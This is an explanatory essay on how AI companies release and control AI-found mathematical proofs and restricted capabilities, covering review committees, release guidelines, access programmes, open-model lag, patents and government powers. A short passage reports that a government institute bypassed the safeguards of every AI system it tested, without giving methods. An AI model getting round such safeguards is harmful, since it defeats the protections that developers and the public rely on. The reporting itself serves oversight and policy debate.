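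OpenAI also claimed a larger result, of which the Yang–Mills proof was only a subproblem. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, describes the larger result as being about the theory of quarks and "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted account of all known particles.

OpenAI's models had produced the Yang–Mills argument by 9 September and finished a version in Lean on 16 October. The company released the AI's output for two other results on the day it announced them, but it gave the Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists. Nobel Prize winner David Gross chaired it, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They had a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language and about a million lines of code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add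 up*, the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November that they were first checking whether the code's definitions meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them. On 10 November they released the code and said they were satisfied that the model had solved the first half of the problem. They withheld the 1,147 pages, which they did not claim to fully understand. On 25 November they published everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed.

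In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought they should check it before passing it on, as they would for anyone. They said the check had been worth making. The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. Tadeusz Balaban developed the main techniques in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

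However, the committee conceded that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. It wants physicists to agree on a policy, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, it will release whatever it receives.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who often criticises hype in physics, thought the secrecy was indefensible. OpenAI had already announced what it had proved, so for a month newspapers could repeat a claim that experts could not examine. The committee compared its delay to the few days that moderators of a preprint server may hold a paper, but moderators don't advertise a paper's conclusion while they hold it. If OpenAI had said nothing until the committee finished, the same check would have done far less harm.

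Woit also disputes the claim itself. Mathematicians can define Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer and finer. A "compactness" argument shows that some selection of these grid theories settles to a limit, but it may reveal little about what the limit is. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays between −1 and 1, so some selection of its terms must settle to a limit, but one selection settles on 1 and another on −1. The limit of the grid theories might be a theory in which particles never affect one another. Under the official description of the prize problem, a compactness argument therefore does not qualify unless its author also establishes properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI has not established enough.

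The committee's stronger tests were meant to address part of this worry by showing that the limit really is Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe wrote the official description with Witten, so he presumably knew what it excluded. It is up to the Clay Mathematics Institute to decide whether the tests are enough for half the prize problem. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", though he doubts it will change how physicists work.

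The bigger claim, OpenAI's "completion of the Standard Model", looks much weaker. Woit points out that it has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model. The committee released this material before it had finished assessing it.

### What mathematicians asked the companies to do

Mathematicians had tried to settle rules for such releases a month before the Yang–Mills announcement. OpenAI had approached several of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Witten and the Fields Medal winners Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality, have accepted no limits on what they may say in public. AGMAI has no power to make decisions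 at any company.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies do so anyway, the paper asks them to release significant results as soon as possible. It also says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it and give talks about it in the usual way.

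When nobody understands a result, the group asks the company to do more:

- search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and cite them;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- supply a formal proof where possible, and say so where there isn't one;
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost;
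- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

The company should also help pay for the work of understanding its theorems. Alonso (2026) mentions fellowships and conferences as examples in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*. Existing non-profit institutions would decide who got the money, so that the company could not choose who explains its theorems.

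A week later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) objected the next day. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and said that OpenAI had ignored the central point of the group's advice. Anthropic did not follow that point either, since Alpöge found the Riemann proof with an internal version of Claude.

OpenAI has followed some of the other advice. It disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families of manuscripts answers one of them, the model succeeded about one time in eleven, which is useful to know before spending a month on a problem with a similar tool. OpenAI also supplied formal proofs for some of the main results. But it had to correct citations after the release, and the Yang–Mills committee found the same fault. That committee's month of secrecy also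 went against the advice to publish quickly, and the advisory group called for the details to be released immediately. The Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained that the companies were not keeping their promises to be more open.

### What outsiders cannot do with an unreleased model

OpenAI described the system behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Astra was the best model OpenAI's customers could use. Anyone could check the proof in Lean, but outsiders could not ask the model why it tried a particular step, give it a related problem, or measure how often it failed.

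They also could not find out how much help it had. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the equations of fluid flow for a year, partly with AI agents. OpenAI says it began its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge. Axios asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, a worry Mestre also raised about the enzyme system. To answer that question, an outsider would need to see the training data, the prompts and their dates.

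Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, suggests that mathematicians who announce a result found with AI agents should follow a rule from experimental science and describe exactly how they used the agents. Other people could then copy and improve the method, and it would be easier to settle who deserves credit.

One of Woit's readers replied that a formal proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a human author to reproduce a flash of inspiration. That is a fair point about whether the theorem is true, but Woit answered that he was concerned with how mathematicians can understand and cope with the new tools, and a Lean certificate contains no information about them. Companies can take a long time to describe their methods voluntarily. Google DeepMind announced the results of AlphaProof, an earlier mathematical system, in July 2024 and published the full method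 in November 2025.

Most mathematicians could not repeat the work even with complete instructions. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $10 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raises the question of open access to research tools. The Next Web reports that the Leiden Declaration calls for public investment in computing as an alternative to the companies' systems. Public computing would let more people run models, but it would not give them access to the model that found the proof.

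### Who gets the restricted abilities

Companies can also release a model but withhold some of what it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk in computer security. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full abilities and planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Under an earlier scheme, from February 2026, individuals could prove their identity to get more help with security work, and companies could apply for their teams.

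Anthropic's first Mythos model found thousands of flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers, and the company judged it too dangerous for public release, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*. Anthropic gave it to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could repair the flaws first. In June 2026 the company described two models together, Claude Fable 5, which ordinary customers use, and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

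OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. Customers working on subjects such as defences against disease could apply to use a less restricted model, and OpenAI would examine each applicant, its purpose and its safety controls. Anthropic has also exempted some vetted customers from its filters on dangerous biology.

These schemes favour people who belong to a recognisable institution. A hospital can show a company its laboratory licence, whereas a self-taught programmer who has found a flaw in an insulin pump may have only a passport. An identity check alone would get him into the mildest security tier, but he would have little chance of getting access to Mythos. In each scheme, the company writes the criteria and judges the applications. Rejected applicants can ask the company to reconsider, but they have no general right to appeal to anyone else.

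People could be given such a right. American laboratories that want to keep anthrax or Ebola must register with the government, and their staff must pass a security check. The regulations allow those who are refused to appeal in writing. An AI company would face far more applicants, so an independent panel might have time to review only a sample of the disputed cases.

OpenAI has some internal checks on its executives. Fortune (2025) reports that a four-person committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. The most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security.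 These rules might stop OpenAI from releasing something dangerous to make money, but they do much less to help a researcher who thinks the company has wrongly refused her request.

### Who owns a discovery

Nobody can patent a theorem, so anyone may use the Riemann hypothesis without paying Anthropic. American courts also don't allow patents on DNA sequences that occur in nature. Nobody could patent the ART repeats as they occur in viruses, but someone who turned them into a gene-editing tool could patent the tool, as researchers did with CRISPR.

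An invention also needs a human inventor to be patented. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications that named his AI system as the inventor, and courts in the United States and Britain rejected them. People can still patent what they invent with AI's help. In November 2025 the American patent office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and to ask whether a person had formed a definite idea of the complete invention. The inventor does not have to know why the invention works, so someone can patent a usable drug without being able to explain how it works.

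The law is less clear when an idea comes from a machine. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a tuberculosis drug. It gives her one molecule and a recipe, she follows the recipe, and the drug works. A court might decide that she had only recognised the model's invention. Since a machine can't legally be an inventor, the molecule would then have no inventor and no patent. Any company could copy the drug once she published it, so she might do better to keep as much as she could secret. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and the patent expires about 20 years after filing, but a trade secret can last forever.

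AI companies' standard terms generally give customers the rights to what a model produces for them. But OpenAI indicated in January 2026 that it expected to get a share of the value through licensing and agreements based on intellectual property as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. A laboratory that depends on one company's model would be in a weak position to refuse such a deal.

OpenAI has so far asked for credit more than money for its mathematical results. It says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for the Navier–Stokes proof, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The proof paper names OpenAI as its author, though the European Mathematical Society notes that it acknowledges the work of both mathematicians and AI models. Naming a company as author fits badly with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*,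 which lists specific authors taking credit for their results among the values of mathematics, and a company can answer questions about a proof only through a person who understands it.

### How far open models are behind

A company loses exclusive control of an ability when somebody publishes a model that is just as good. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch measured how long open models took to match each score on an index that combines many tests. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used other organisations' data to put the gap at between four and eight months.

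Both estimates are now about a year old, and they compare released models. A company that keeps its best model to itself has a longer lead. If it finishes a model in January and starts selling it in July, and an open model catches up four months later, its lead over open models is ten months. The gap can also be wider for a particular skill than on average, since developers may tune models to do well on popular tests.

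People with the same model would still be unequal if some had far more computing power. A graduate student with one good computer and an open copy of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof would need decades to match what OpenAI's 10,000 agents did in under four days. For long searches, control of computers may therefore last longer than control of models. Control of computers matters much less when one good answer is enough, as it might be for someone looking for a flaw in a program.

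Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's ability through ordinary use, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 false accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Companies can try to block such accounts, but their business depends on selling answers.

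Restrictions within a model are imperfect too. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder, and some safeguards took experts hours to bypass instead of minutes. That delay will put off a casual user, but probably not a determined group. Companies therefore also watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

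### When somebody else finds the same thing

A company could guard its model perfectly and still lose exclusive control of a discovery because someone else made it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages using the product of two large primes. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997. But three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977, four years after Cocks, and it became a foundation of internet security.

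Research on software flaws suggests how long knowledge can stay secret. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that other people found and disclosed 5.7% of them in a year. Another study that year, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. Half of a collection would lose its secrecy in nearly 12 years at 5.7% a year, or in about three years at 20%. Both studies came before AI could search for flaws, and two companies with similar models may well find similar things.

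The night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Scientific American reports, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can also break down. Mathematicians widely saw that result as a step towards the bigger problem. The discoveries were not independent, because a rumour had prompted OpenAI to try. They are therefore better evidence for what Bostrom calls an idea hazard than for how quickly independent discovery can happen. Hearing that a problem can be solved may be enough for someone with a very capable model and $10 million to solve it.

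The basic approach was also public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it before OpenAI's model used it. In the Yang–Mills case, the model also built on Balaban's published work, and Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were already posting work on the same theory. They said they had their own existence proof, although it ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. A result is hardest to keep secret when the earlier steps are public and the last one is short.

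A discovery that depends on private data should stay exclusive for longer. A rival would have to do the laboratory work to repeat Leash's 44 billion measurements, however good its model. A treatment whose effect shows up only in a hospital's own records should also stay exclusive for longer.

### What governments can require

Governments can force the disclosure of some knowledge and keep some of it secret, but most of their powers depend on knowing that the knowledge exists. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information from a developer, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and it is much less clear how they apply to a model that a company in San Francisco uses only to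 prove theorems.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers more of what companies do internally. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Yang–Mills proof. It also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which might eventually give universities more access than any disclosure rule would.

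International trade rules let a government authorise someone else to make a patented invention, such as a drug, without the owner's consent, usually for a fee to the owner. This works because a patent has to describe the invention. If a company has kept its manufacturing method secret, a licence to copy the drug doesn't reveal the method.

American law is stronger on secrecy. The patent office can forbid an inventor from publishing an application if a defence agency considers it a threat to national security, and about 6,000 such orders are in force. A company that never applies for a patent avoids this check. But the law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anybody creates it, and that could include a design from an AI system.

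A government has the least control over a model that somebody has already published abroad. It can punish people at home for hosting the model or using it to commit a crime, but it can't recall the copies. An American secrecy order also doesn't bind a laboratory in China that makes the same discovery.
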